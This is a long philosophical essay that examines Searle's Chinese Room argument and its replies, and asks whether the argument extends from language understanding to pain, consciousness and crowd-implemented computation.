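# Chinese Room arguments about consciousness and sensory-motor capacities

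## The original argument and its four steps

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about computers and minds that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese questions. The answers are good enough to fool a native speaker, yet the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding a language, and he thought the same held for every other mental capacity.

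That wider conclusion covers capacities that seem quite unlike reading a story. One is consciousness, which means having experiences that feel some way, such as pain or seeing red. Another is sensory-motor competence, the ability to detect things and act on them with a body, as in catching a ball, with or without experiencing anything. Whether Searle's reasoning carries over to these capacities depends on which parts of it rely on something special to language.

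### Hamburgers in Chinese

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) takes this work as its example and describes two such stories. In the first, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, he is very pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip. Any reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no for the first story and yes for the second, though neither story contains that information. Schank's programs could also answer correctly because they used a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants, to fill the gaps.

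Searle then imagines himself in the computer's place. He is alone in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the ones he receives. The rules identify symbols only by their shape, which is what Searle means by calling the symbols "formal". Without his knowing, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

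Searle then supposes that he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. The same people also send in stories in English, and from outside, his answers to questions about those look equally good. But when Searle reads the English word "hamburger", he knows that it refers to hamburgers. He could handle the Chinese word for hamburger all day and still not be able to pick it out from the others or say that the story had any food in it.

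### Two claims under one name

Searle's target is a view he calls strong AI. (Weak AI, to which he has no objection, treats the computer only as a useful tool for studying minds.) Strong AI is really a pair of claims:

- The sufficiency claim: a computer running the right program literally understands the story.
- The explanation claim: the program explains how human beings understand stories.

The encyclopedia.com entry *Chinese Room Argument* describes a single research programme, computationalism, which holds that cognitive science has to find the computations the brain performs, and that any system that performs them will have the same mental states. These two claims are usually made together, but either could be true while the other is false.

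A program could help explain human understanding without being sufficient for it. The brain might run something like Schank's program, and this may be how people work out that the burnt hamburger went uneaten. But understanding might also require something else, such as a certain brain chemistry or a history of dealing with actual food. In that case, the program would explain a good deal about human understanding, but a computer running the same program would understand nothing. Searle accepts this as an empirical possibility, saying that a program that is not the whole story "may be part of the story", but he thinks nobody has given a reason to believe it.

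A program could also be sufficient for understanding without explaining how humans understand. Two machines can produce the same outputs from the same inputs in different ways, as one calculator might add by counting and another by looking up sums in a table. Similarly, a program might be enough for understanding in any system that runs it, even if human brains understand by means of a different program or without one.

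The Chinese Room weakens the sufficiency claim much more than the explanation claim. It offers a counterexample to sufficiency, a case where the program runs without understanding. Searle says outright that he has not shown the explanation claim to be false, only that it looks incredible once one compares reading English with shuffling squiggles. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, quoted in Damper's *The Chinese Room Argument*, holds that the room shows cognition cannot be all computation but does not show that it involves no computation, and that Searle drew a stronger conclusion than his argument supports. That seems logically right, since a case without understanding cannot settle what goes on in people who do understand.

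### From Chinese to any capacity

Aimed at the sufficiency claim alone, the argument is a short reductio ad absurdum: assume what the opponent believes and derive something false. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* has three lines, which come to this:

1. If strong AI is true, then some program C is such that whatever runs C understands Chinese as a result.
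2. Searle could run C and not understand Chinese as a result.
3. So strong AI is false.

The second line assumes that a person could run the program, that he would remain ignorant after doing so, and that he is the thing that runs C. If the thing that runs C is instead the person together with the rulebook and the scratch paper, his ignorance is no counterexample, because the claim was not that the person himself would understand. As the encyclopedia points out, the argument depends heavily on what is supposed to acquire the understanding, and Schank himself attributed it to the computer in one place and to the program in another.

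It helps to spread the argument over more lines and to replace Chinese with any capacity X. The operator is the person who carries out the program by hand.

1. Sufficiency: some program P is enough for X, so that whatever runs P has X as a result.
2. Hand execution: a person could run P by hand.
3. Absence: that person would not gain X by running P.
4. Transfer: if the operator does not gain X, then nothing else gains X from the run either.

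Hand execution, absence and transfer together imply that P can be run without giving X to anyone or anything, which contradicts sufficiency. If the reasoning works for any program P, then no program is sufficient for X. The defender of strong AI supplies the sufficiency step. Searle has to supply the other three, and his argument fails if any of them is missing.

The argument is about whether someone could gain an understanding of Chinese by running the program. A fluent Chinese speaker working in the room would understand every question, but only because she already knew the language. Searle therefore picks a language he does not know at all, so that any understanding could come only from the program.

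Searle meant the argument to be general. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) wrote that "What goes for Chinese goes for other forms of cognition as well", and he included perception among them. In an address on whether the brain is a digital computer, he spoke of running the steps in a program for "some mental capacity", with Chinese as the example. Ten years earlier he had written that love and pain are neither harder nor easier for a computer than cognition is. But the argument extends to a new X only if hand execution, absence and transfer are all true of X, and their holding for Chinese (if they do) doesn't guarantee that.

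### Three steps in the language case

Whether running a program is sufficient for understanding depends on what "understand" means. Schank explained in 1978 that he meant his program SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in a story. In that sense SAM does understand, and no thought experiment could show otherwise. Searle was disputing a stronger claim, that the cognition of computers is exactly the same as that of human beings, which he found in the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. He granted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English better than French and French better than German. But he said that he understands no Chinese at all, and that the computer's understanding is also zero.

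The program looks easy to execute by hand, since its rules identify symbols by shape and anyone who reads English and can compare shapes can follow them. Alan Turing had already described a "paper machine" in 1948, a chess program in plain English that a person could work through without knowing how to play chess. A patient operator might manage this for SAM, with its handful of restaurant questions. For a program that could hold an open-ended conversation, the job would be extremely long, and some critics think this matters. Damper argues that Searle claims to know what it would be like to be such an operator, when no one knows because the task is so far beyond human powers. This is a fair warning about trusting one's imagination, but it seems less worrying for the one fact the argument needs, which is that rules about shapes contain nothing about what the shapes stand for, however many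 rules there are and however fast they are followed.

In 1991 Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who did much to develop the computational theory of mind, raised another objection to hand execution. He argued that in a genuine run of a program each symbol must directly cause the next, with no person in between, so Searle in the room is not running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met. He said it implied that the man fails to carry out the steps precisely because he set out to carry them out. Searle seems right here. An implementation is usually understood as a physical process that carries out a program and would also have followed it on other inputs. The operator meets that standard, because he would have looked up a different rule if he had been given a different question.

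The language version of the argument is strongest at the absence step, the claim that the operator doesn't understand Chinese. He says he doesn't, and his report can be checked. If asked in English whether the man ate the hamburger, he would have no idea that the symbols concerned a man or a hamburger. Larry Hauser objects that Searle might understand Chinese without the usual awareness of it, even though it seems to him that he understands nothing. Damper recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote and feeling that he understood them more and more as he used them to solve problems, which suggests that the operator's understanding might grow in the same way. But Damper himself notes that a schoolchild has a teacher and problems to solve, while the operator has been cut off from everything that could connect a symbol with its meaning. If the operator does understand Chinese, that understanding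 lets him do nothing in Chinese except follow the rulebook.

### The systems reply and internalisation

In the remaining step, transfer, Searle extends his conclusion about himself to the machine by saying that the computer has nothing more than he has in the case where he understands nothing. The most common objection, which he heard at Berkeley and called the systems reply, is that the whole system understands, rather than the man. He is one component of it, like the processor in a computer, along with the ledger with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored Chinese symbols.

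Searle answers that the operator could internalise the whole system by memorising the ledger and the symbols and doing all the calculations in his head. He could then leave the room and work outdoors. Nothing in the system would lie outside him, yet he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

A critic might say that the memorised program forms a second subsystem in the man's head, which understands Chinese while the first understands English. Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He adds that the only reason to believe the second subsystem understands Chinese is that it has the right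 inputs, outputs and program, and whether these are enough for understanding is the point in dispute. If they were enough, he argues, we might have to say that the stomach understands too, since digestion can also be described as information processing.

Harnad considers internalisation decisive. The philosopher Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, thinks it fails. Of the objections to it, his matters most for the later cases. It has two parts, one for the version set in the room and one for the version set outdoors.

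Searle argues that because the operator does not understand, the system he is part of does not understand either. This inference from part to whole is invalid. A company may have sold plenty of pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner has never sold any. Damper objects that companies are a poor comparison, since a company is a legal entity whose purpose is to act as a proxy for an individual. That is true, but it doesn't make the inference valid. One example with a true premise and a false conclusion is enough to show that a form of argument is invalid, however different its subject.

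In the outdoor version, the system is part of the operator instead of the other way round. Copeland grants that the argument is now valid, provided Searle adds the premise that no part of a person can do something the person can't. Searle never argues for this premise, and Copeland offers a counterexample. Researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small patch of his cortex, without harming any of his faculties. They wire the patch to a keyboard and a screen, and it proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man doesn't follow any of this and can't prove the theorems himself, even though a part of him can.

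Searle could reply that the man can prove the theorems after all, since a part of him does. But then the man's sincere "I can't" would not be evidence that he can't, and the operator's "I don't understand" would not be evidence that he doesn't understand. Searle relies on the operator's statement to support absence, so this reply would save transfer only by giving up absence.

There is one difference between the two stories that a defender of Searle might use. The patch of cortex does its proofs by itself, while the operator deliberately performs each step of the Chinese program. Perhaps whatever a person does consciously and on purpose can't add up to an understanding that the person lacks. But this would be a new principle, narrower than the one about parts, and it would need an argument of its own. Ned Block, in the exchange that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* reconstructs,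 describes the case in a way that the narrower principle would have to rule out: the operator is an English-understanding system which does not itself understand Chinese but which implements a system that does. (On a related view, the virtual mind reply, the run creates a new mind distinct from both operator and system.)

Copeland agrees with Searle that Schank's program understands nothing, but he thinks the argument gives no reason to believe this. He also accepts Searle's charge that simply asserting the systems reply begs the question. Damper sees little difference between Copeland's objection and the systems reply, because a systems reply that says only that understanding *could* reside in the whole would already cover Copeland's point. If Damper is right, the systems reply is stronger for it. Searle concludes that no program is *ever* sufficient for understanding, so his opponents need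 only show that the operator's ignorance leaves the question about the system open. It does appear to leave it open, which makes transfer the weakest step in the original argument.

### The argument from premises

Searle has a second argument, which makes no mention of an operator. He gave it as a set of axioms, and in the 1990 article they run roughly as follows:

1. Programs are formal: they consist of rules for handling symbols by shape (syntax).
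2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.

It follows that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. Searle adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else capable of causing a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. He also infers that human brains cannot produce mental phenomena solely by running a program. Because of the word "solely", this conclusion is compatible with a modest form of the explanation claim, in which the program is one part of what explains the mind.

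Philosophers call the aboutness in the second axiom intentionality, a term that has no special connection to intending. A belief about hamburgers has intentionality, and so does a wish for chocolate or a thought about Harry Potter. Searle says that not every mental state has it, and he names undirected anxiety and depression as exceptions.

The room is usually taken to support the argument's third axiom. Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who replied to Searle in the same magazine, spoke of "shoring up axiom 3", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. The operator has all the syntax and still has no meanings, so syntax does not bring meanings with it. But this support is only as strong as the four steps. If Copeland is right about transfer, the room shows only that following the syntax doesn't give meanings to the *operator*, while the axiom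 applies to anything whatever.

Searle sometimes writes as though the axiom needs no support. He says that at one level it is true by definition, and later in the same article he calls it a logical truth. He points out that the shuffled symbols could stand for chess moves or stock market predictions, and that nothing in their shapes favours one reading over another. If the axiom is true by definition, the room only illustrates it. But a claim true by definition is about syntax in the abstract, and a running computer is more than that. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, makes the point with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is the slide from the recipe on the page to the baking. Searle would say that the crumbliness comes from the flour and the oven,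 whereas proponents of strong AI hold that the material doesn't matter. The analogy is imperfect, because a cake recipe specifies its ingredients and a program does not. But the two sides dispute whether the organisation that a program imposes on its material could be enough for a mind, and a definition of "syntax" won't settle that.

The four steps also apply more widely than the argument from premises, since any X can be put into them. The argument from premises applies to X because X has content, so it would need a different second axiom to cover a capacity that need not involve content.

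### What each new case has to settle

Strong AI rests on a more general theory, functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role. The standard comparison is with a door stop, which can be wood, rubber or a pile of books, as long as it holds the door. On this view, pain is whatever state tissue damage typically causes and that in turn makes a creature wince and pull away. Computational functionalism adds that the right computation is enough to fill the role, and the Chinese Room most directly threatens this version. A functionalist who thinks the role includes more than computation, such as causal links between symbols and the things they stand for, can accept all of Searle's argument about the man in the room.

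In 2010 Searle restated his conclusion, saying he had shown that a program is insufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift from understanding to consciousness. Someone might hold that running a program can create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without knowing any language. So the four steps need to be applied to each capacity separately, with different questions.

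Does anyone claim that a program alone is sufficient for this capacity, or only a program together with a body, a certain kind of material, or a certain kind of connection to the world? Is the claim about having the capacity, or about explaining how human beings have it?

Can a person carry out by hand everything that is supposed to be enough, or only the computational part? Does it matter how long the person takes?

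For the absence step, would the operator really fail to gain the capacity, and how could anyone tell? With Chinese, we can choose an operator who knows none and then ask him whether he understands it. Can we still do both when the argument is about a different capacity?

The transfer step raises the questions of what else might have the capacity if the operator lacks it, and whether everything relevant is inside him once he has memorised the program.

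## A person who carries out a program for pain

Suppose a programmer claims to have written a program that gives whatever runs it a toothache. Its input is a string of symbols that encode damage to a lower left molar. The program's rules do roughly what a functionalist thinks pain does in a person. They mark a spot on a map of the body, push other tasks aside, set the goal of making the damage stop, and store a record that will discourage whatever led to the damage. The output is a second string, which would make a body wince and clutch its jaw if the program were connected to one.

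An operator memorises the rules of a program for toothache, as Searle's operator memorised the Chinese ledger, and works through them in his head without being told what the symbols encode. He compares shapes, recalls the rule that applies and changes an entry in a memorised table. He ends up with the string that would have produced a wince. If running the program were enough for a toothache, he should have had one, but his teeth feel the same as when he started.

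Some functionalists would not assert the sufficiency step. They hold that pain requires actual tissue damage and wincing, so they can agree that the operator feels nothing. But a computational functionalist has some reason to leave the body out. Harnad (2012), in *Minds, Brains and Turing*, remarks that a person can have a toothache in a tooth that is no longer there. If the damage can be missing, then whatever is enough for the pain would seem to lie further inside the person, where the program is supposed to be.

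A person could carry out a program for pain by hand, much as with the Chinese program, because the rules concern only shapes. Working through a minute of toothache might take him centuries. Daniel Dennett thinks such slowness matters for intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings is not intelligent in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Maudlin replied in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking or consciousness. Maudlin's view seems better for pain, since whether a toothache hurts does not depend on keeping up with one's surroundings.

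### Why it has to be a particular experience

The absence step fails if X is consciousness in general, though that choice would be simpler. The operator has to read, compare and remember, so he is conscious before he begins. Searle could choose a language he didn't know, but an operator who lacked consciousness couldn't later report that he had lacked it.

The argument needs an experience that the operator isn't already having and that the program is supposed to supply. One might defend the absence step by saying only that the operator does not *gain* consciousness from the run. That is true, but only because he was already conscious, just as a fluent Chinese speaker would gain no Chinese from working in the room, so it reveals nothing about the program. Searle also described his own example in terms of what the program adds. The man in the room already has intentionality, and Searle wrote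 in 1980 that putting him into the system shows that the program "carries no additional intentionality".

The thought experiment works better with a pain that the operator has no other reason to feel. Centuries of looking up rules in his head might well give him a headache, and a headache program would then appear to work. It also helps to have him run a program of the same length for a different experience, such as the smell of coffee. If running the programs produces the experiences, he should feel pain during one run and smell coffee during the other. If the only difference he notices is the order of the shapes, neither program has given him the intended experience.

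The pain version of the argument tests only the claim that a program is enough for a *particular* experience. Someone could claim instead that a certain program makes whatever runs it conscious in some way, while the hardware determines which experiences it has. The operator can't refute this, because he is conscious in some way while he runs the program. I don't think this reply avoids the problem very easily, and a computational functionalist might agree, because causal roles are meant to define particular states such as pain, and a program that fixed no particular state would be a strange candidate for a theory of the mind.

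### Unnoticed understanding, unfelt pain

In the Chinese case, the claim that understanding is absent rests on the operator's statement that he understands nothing. Hauser thinks the operator might understand Chinese without noticing, and accuses Searle of making the same mistake as Descartes. Descartes could clearly imagine existing without his body and inferred that he could do so. According to Hauser, Searle similarly infers that the operator understands nothing from how it seems to the operator.

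Harnad argues that the operator knows he doesn't understand Chinese because he lacks a feeling. It feels like something to understand a language, and only the operator can tell whether he has that feeling. The philosopher William Robinson gave a different answer when he debated Harnad in the online discussion *Minds, Brains and Turing* (2011). Suppose the people outside pass in a Chinese note saying that anyone who would like a hamburger should press the green button. The operator hands back a polite and perfect reply in Chinese, but he sits next to the button without pressing it, even as he gets hungrier. For Robinson, this is enough to show that he didn't understand the note, and the operator's feelings are "neither here nor there". People can be blind and deny it, so a person might also understand a language and wrongly think he doesn't.

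Harnad replied that he meant the feeling *of* understanding, not feelings *about* one's understanding. He also doubts that unnoticed understanding could last. We say that someone knows a phone number if his fingers can dial it even when he can't recall it, but writing to a pen pal for forty years without grasping a word would be more like sleepwalking or speaking in tongues than understanding a language.

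If Robinson's suggestion is applied to pain, a person would have to be in agony while under the illusion that nothing hurt, and it is hard to see what this could mean. Harnad points out that someone with a toothache can doubt that the tooth is the cause, that he still has the tooth, or even that there is an outside world, but he can't doubt that he is feeling something. This point is about pains people have, whereas the absence step concerns a pain the operator lacks, which leaves a little more room for error. A person may notice a dull ache only when it stops, and wonder whether he had been feeling it all along. The program should therefore be for a bad toothache, which nobody would overlook for centuries.

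The argument is about having an experience, and a pain that nobody feels is not an experience. A functionalist could still insist that the operator contains a state with the causal role of pain, and that this state is pain whether or not anybody feels it. Functionalists are free to use the word that way, as Schank was free to say what he meant by "understand".

The operator might also be producing a pain that he fails to recognise because he runs the program so slowly. The Churchlands imagined a man who waves a magnet in a dark room and sees no light. His failure doesn't refute Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves, because his waves are much too slow to see. Steven Pinker thinks Searle has similarly slowed computation down until people no longer recognise it as understanding. Most people will find the comparison less helpful for pain. An electromagnetic wave that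 nobody can see is still a wave, but it is not obvious what a pain would be if its subject could not feel it.

The absence step is therefore stronger for pain than for Chinese, at least as regards the operator himself, but it is also harder for other people to check. Robinson's green button lets them check what the operator says about understanding Chinese. They can also watch whether he holds his jaw, but they have to take his word on whether he feels pain.

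### Harnad's periscope

The operator's report would matter much less if it told us only about the operator. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) starts from the old problem of how we can tell whether any body but our own has a mind. We judge other people by how they look and act, but we can't feel their toothaches. Leibniz posed the problem for a machine in the *Monadology*. He imagined a thinking and feeling machine enlarged to the size of a mill, and said that a visitor walking around inside would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. But the visitor is still an observer, so he would see only the parts even if the mill were in pain.

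In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), Harnad argues that there is one exception to this barrier, which he calls Searle's periscope. To check directly whether something is in pain, one would have to become that thing, and this is normally impossible. Computationalists, however, hold two views that together make it possible:

1. Mental states are just computational states, the states of a physical system that is running the right program.
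2. Computational states are independent of the hardware. Physically very different systems can be in the same one.

If both are true, a person who runs the program gets into the same computational state as the computer and can notice whether the mental state comes with it. All systems that run the program have the same computational properties, so if running it doesn't give him a toothache, it doesn't give any other system one either.

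Harnad allows two ways of avoiding the periscope. A defender of the program can say that the hardware matters, so that a silicon computer running the program feels pain and the operator doesn't, but this gives up the second view. Or he can say that the state was never conscious, but then it isn't a toothache. The periscope also works only on pure computation. If some necessary part of a system is not computation, such as Harnad's sensors, the operator can't be the whole system, so he can't tell from his own experience whether it is in pain.

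The weak point is the idea that the operator "gets into" the computer's state. If computationalism is true, his own mind is the running of some program Q, and he uses Q to carry out the toothache program, much as one computer can imitate another. What he feels and says would then depend on Q. His report that nothing hurts shows that Q has not produced a toothache, as a computationalist would expect. To know whether the toothache program has produced one, we would need a report from whatever subject goes with that program, if there is one.

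### A second subject in the same head

According to the virtual mind reply, the pain could belong to a new mind that running the program creates. This mind is identical with neither the operator nor the whole system. The systems reply, by contrast, credits the capacity to the operator together with his rules and records. On the virtual mind reply, the sufficiency claim becomes that running the program creates something that has a toothache, rather than that whatever runs the program has one. An operator who has no toothache is therefore not a counterexample.

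The philosopher David Cole defended the reply most fully, in papers that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He notes that Searle says very little about the conversation. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions play no part in them. Cole concludes that *if* running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle.

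In Cole's second argument, one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers express different sets of memories and beliefs, and each answerer denies knowing the other's language. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so if there are minds here, there are two. They can't both be the operator, and there is no good reason to identify the operator with one rather than the other.

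A program for pain could answer as two people, one with a raging toothache and the other comfortable in a warm bath. Neither set of answers describes how the operator feels. The example also shows a gap in the original toothache program, which has rules for pain but includes very little of the person who would feel it. A defender will probably say that only a program for a whole mind with a toothache could be enough, and with a program of that size it is easier to imagine a second subject besides the operator.

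Maudlin wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", a reply he credits to Marvin Minsky and to Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers treats the operator as a demon who only helps the causal process along. He says we might have "two mental systems realized within the same physical space", with one organisation giving rise to the Chinese speaker's experiences and a quite different one giving rise to the demon's.

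This reply is at least as hard to dismiss for pain as it is for Chinese. People don't feel one another's toothaches, and nobody takes that as evidence that other people aren't in pain. Likewise, the operator knows whether he is in pain, but not whether anyone else is. Having him memorise the program doesn't change this unless we also assume that nothing inside a person can feel what the person doesn't. That assumption is Copeland's disputed premise about parts, applied to feeling, and there is some evidence against it. Roger Sperry's experiments on people with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres suggest that one brain may support two centres of consciousness.

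However, none of this shows that there *is* a second subject. Cole's arguments are conditional, and his two answerers could be like characters in a video game, which the encyclopedia offers as a familiar model of virtual agents. One character can be clever and another stupid, so neither is identical with the console. But when a character is shot and screams, players don't suppose that anyone is in pain. We can describe two agents in such a game, but it would take a further argument to show that either of them feels anything.

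### Two answers and an experiment

Harnad thinks the second subject is an invention to save the theory. Its defenders must suppose that memorising and shuffling a great many meaningless symbols creates another conscious being in the operator's head, without his knowledge. He says that speculation of this kind could save even creationism. We do suspect multiple personality when someone talks sense in a language he sincerely says he doesn't know, but in that disorder the personalities usually appear one at a time. The operator is following rules, which is a much simpler explanation of what he does. Harnad thinks the defenders are reading their own interpretations back out of the symbols. In *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors* (1990), he compares this to projecting a meaning onto tea leaves and then defending it by reading more of the same meaning from them.

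The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing, and finds it very implausible that carrying out a procedure brings with it "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that does not affect the consciousness of the person doing it.

The force of these answers depends on who has the burden of proof. Harnad admits that the possibility of a second mind shows that the argument is "not a proof", though he thinks its prediction is still the only plausible one. The second subject is also less of an afterthought than he suggests, because if the toothache program really is enough for a toothache and the operator doesn't have one, someone or something else must. A computationalist who already had good reasons for the theory could accept this as a surprising consequence. Without such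 reasons, there is no cause to believe in the second subject. The program's good answers provide little reason, since both sides agree that it would produce them whether or not the second subject existed.

The computer scientist Patrick Hayes objected to an earlier step in the argument, the execution of the program by hand. In the *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (1992), by Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, he held that a real implementation must be mindless and mechanical, and that only a real implementation can give rise to a virtual mind. Block saw no reason why an implementation that includes a mind could not be real. Block seems right, for the same reason that counted against Fodor, because the operator would have followed a different rule if he had received a different input. Hayes would also have to explain why a program that could produce a toothache when run by a mindless machine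 could not do so when run by a conscious person.

In 2005 Christian Kaernbach tested the virtual mind reply in a behavioural experiment. He used a finite field, a small set of numbers whose sums and products always fall within the set, and replaced the numbers with letters so that participants saw only rules for combining letters. They worked first from a table and later from memory, like Searle's operator when he leaves the room. They mastered the rules and reported no knowledge of what the letters stood for. Kaernbach then compared their pattern of reaction times with that of a control group who had been told what the letters stood for. The two patterns might match if some part of the uninformed participants understood the arithmetic. They did match quite closely, but Kaernbach found no trace of hidden knowledge and attributed the match to memory load and the effect of one response on the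 next, both of which depend only on the rules.

This is decent evidence, at least for a small task, against the idea that people who memorise rules pick up the meaning without noticing. It is weaker evidence against virtual minds, because nobody claims that a few rules of arithmetic are enough for a mind. A second subject created by carrying out the rules would also have to wait for the participant to perform each step, so there is no clear reason to expect its knowledge to affect the participant's reaction times. The method also could not easily detect a second subject's pain.

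### From understanding to consciousness

Searle first presented his argument as one about intentionality rather than consciousness. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, he says that his main aim is to show that running a program is never sufficient for intentionality. The paper mentions consciousness only in passing, as something that an artificial machine with the right chemistry might produce. By 1990, on Harnad's reading, Searle was moving towards the view that talk of unconscious mental states makes sense only for beings that are otherwise conscious. Chalmers observed in 1996 that Searle's later writings show consciousness to be the real issue, because Searle takes it to be necessary for intentionality. Searle put consciousness first in his 2010 restatement of the argument.

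The Stanford Encyclopedia seems right that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift. If we grant Searle that nothing can understand without being conscious, then showing that no program is enough for consciousness would also show that no program is enough for understanding. But the 1980 argument concludes only that no program is enough for understanding, and it doesn't follow that no program is enough for consciousness. For that, Searle would need the premise that everything conscious understands, which is much less plausible.

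Harnad's account of the operator offers another way to apply the Chinese Room argument to pain. If what the operator lacks is the feeling of understanding Chinese, then the argument was already about a particular experience, and pain is a second example. Harnad makes this point by comparing understanding with a headache, since in both cases a person feels something beyond anything he can do. But this works only if understanding involves a feeling, and philosophers disagree about that.

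Searle holds that a state with intentionality of its own must be at least potentially conscious. He thinks a computer's states, like a printed sentence, are about something only because people interpret them. In *Original Intentionality Is Phenomenal Intentionality* (2013), Terence Horgan likewise argues that the aboutness a state has in its own right is the aboutness of experience. For Harnad, "understanding" just means the relevant abilities plus feeling.

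Dennett thinks Searle confuses the claim that meaning can't come from syntax with the claim that *awareness* of meaning can't. The charge has some force against the Chinese Room argument, because the operator's evidence is that he isn't aware of what the symbols mean, and on several theories of meaning they could still mean something. On one such theory, a state represents kiwis if it has the right causal connection to kiwis, even if the system that contains the state doesn't know this. Robinson gives the example of a household robot that has shopped for him for years and now reports, correctly, that it has connected his new speakers. He thinks the robot plainly knows what "speaker" means, even if it feels nothing. In his view, feeling matters instead to whether the robot deserves moral concern.

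The toothache program avoids this dispute. Dennett's distinction between having a meaning and being aware of it has no obvious counterpart for pain, since it is hard to distinguish feeling a toothache from being aware of feeling one. For a Chinese Room argument about consciousness, it is therefore better to start from pain than from Chinese, which requires adding a theory of understanding.

### Syntax and feeling

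Searle's argument from premises also needs a new version, since its second axiom is about content, and it is controversial whether pain has any. For consciousness, the axioms would be:

1. Programs are formal, as before.
2. Conscious minds have experiences, which feel some way.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes feeling nor suffices for it.

If the axioms are true, programs neither constitute conscious minds nor suffice for them. The first two axioms seem true, so whether the argument is sound depends on the third.

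In the original argument the third axiom had some independent support, because a symbol's shape doesn't determine what it stands for. Logicians specify the rules of a formal language first and add its meanings separately. This support doesn't extend to feeling, because nobody makes a state painful by interpreting it. A computational functionalist can therefore accept that the toothache program's symbols could equally well describe the weather over Norway. He will say that running the program hurts under either interpretation, because the pain comes from the pattern of causes. Many people will find this view hard to believe, but it isn't contradictory.

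Chalmers's parody about recipes and cakes raises the same objection here as before. A program on a shelf isn't in pain, just as a recipe on paper isn't crumbly. As Dennett notes, a program on a shelf can't even add. If "syntax by itself" means the program on the shelf, the third axiom is true and no one ever denied it. If it means a running program, the axiom amounts to the claim that computational functionalism is false about experience, and that claim needs an argument. The obvious candidate is the case of the operator with the healthy teeth, which depends entirely on the transfer step.

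Searle's best answer to the parody is still that a recipe specifies its ingredients and a program does not. His 2010 statement makes the point more exact. He points out that two systems can run the same program with no material in common, as long as they share a pattern of steps. The question is then whether that pattern could be enough for pain, whatever the powers of a particular machine. Searle says that specifying a system by its program must leave out the biological powers by which brains cause mental processes. He is right, but a computational functionalist thinks those powers matter to pain only as one way of carrying out the pattern.

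## A brain's activity reproduced by people, water pipes or chips

Computational functionalists think pain comes from a pattern of causes. If they are right, one person with a rulebook could carry out the pattern, but so could a crowd that divided the steps among its members, or water running through pipes. Critics of functionalism described such crowds well before Searle described his room. Their cases look like larger versions of his, except that nobody in a crowd carries out the whole program, so nobody can report what running it felt like.

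### Crowds

The earliest of these cases comes from "The Game" (1961), a short story by Anatoly Mickevich, a Soviet physicist who wrote as A. Dneprov. The English translation appears in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018). In the story, Professor Zarubin persuades all fourteen hundred delegates to a congress of young mathematicians to spend a Sunday in Lenin Stadium. Each delegate receives binary numbers from a neighbour, performs a simple operation on them (the narrator drops everything after the first four digits), and passes on the result. After about four hours, the narrator has no idea what the numbers were for.

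The next day Zarubin asks who speaks Portuguese, and nobody does. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and the Russian translation the delegates produced at the stadium. One word of the translation is garbled because a bored student went home early. The delegates had been acting as a Ural, a Soviet computer, with the Georgian delegation as its memory and the Russians in charge of the dictionary.

Zarubin concludes that machines can't think, and only one delegate, Golovin, objects. He says that the players acted like individual switches or neurons, and nobody claimed that a single neuron has thoughts. This is the systems reply, made nineteen years before Searle answered it. Golovin sits down when Zarubin asks whether the air over the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts", but he gives up too soon, since Zarubin has only mocked the idea. Still, Golovin's comparison with neurons would be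 more persuasive if the crowd had been organised like a brain rather than a Ural computer.

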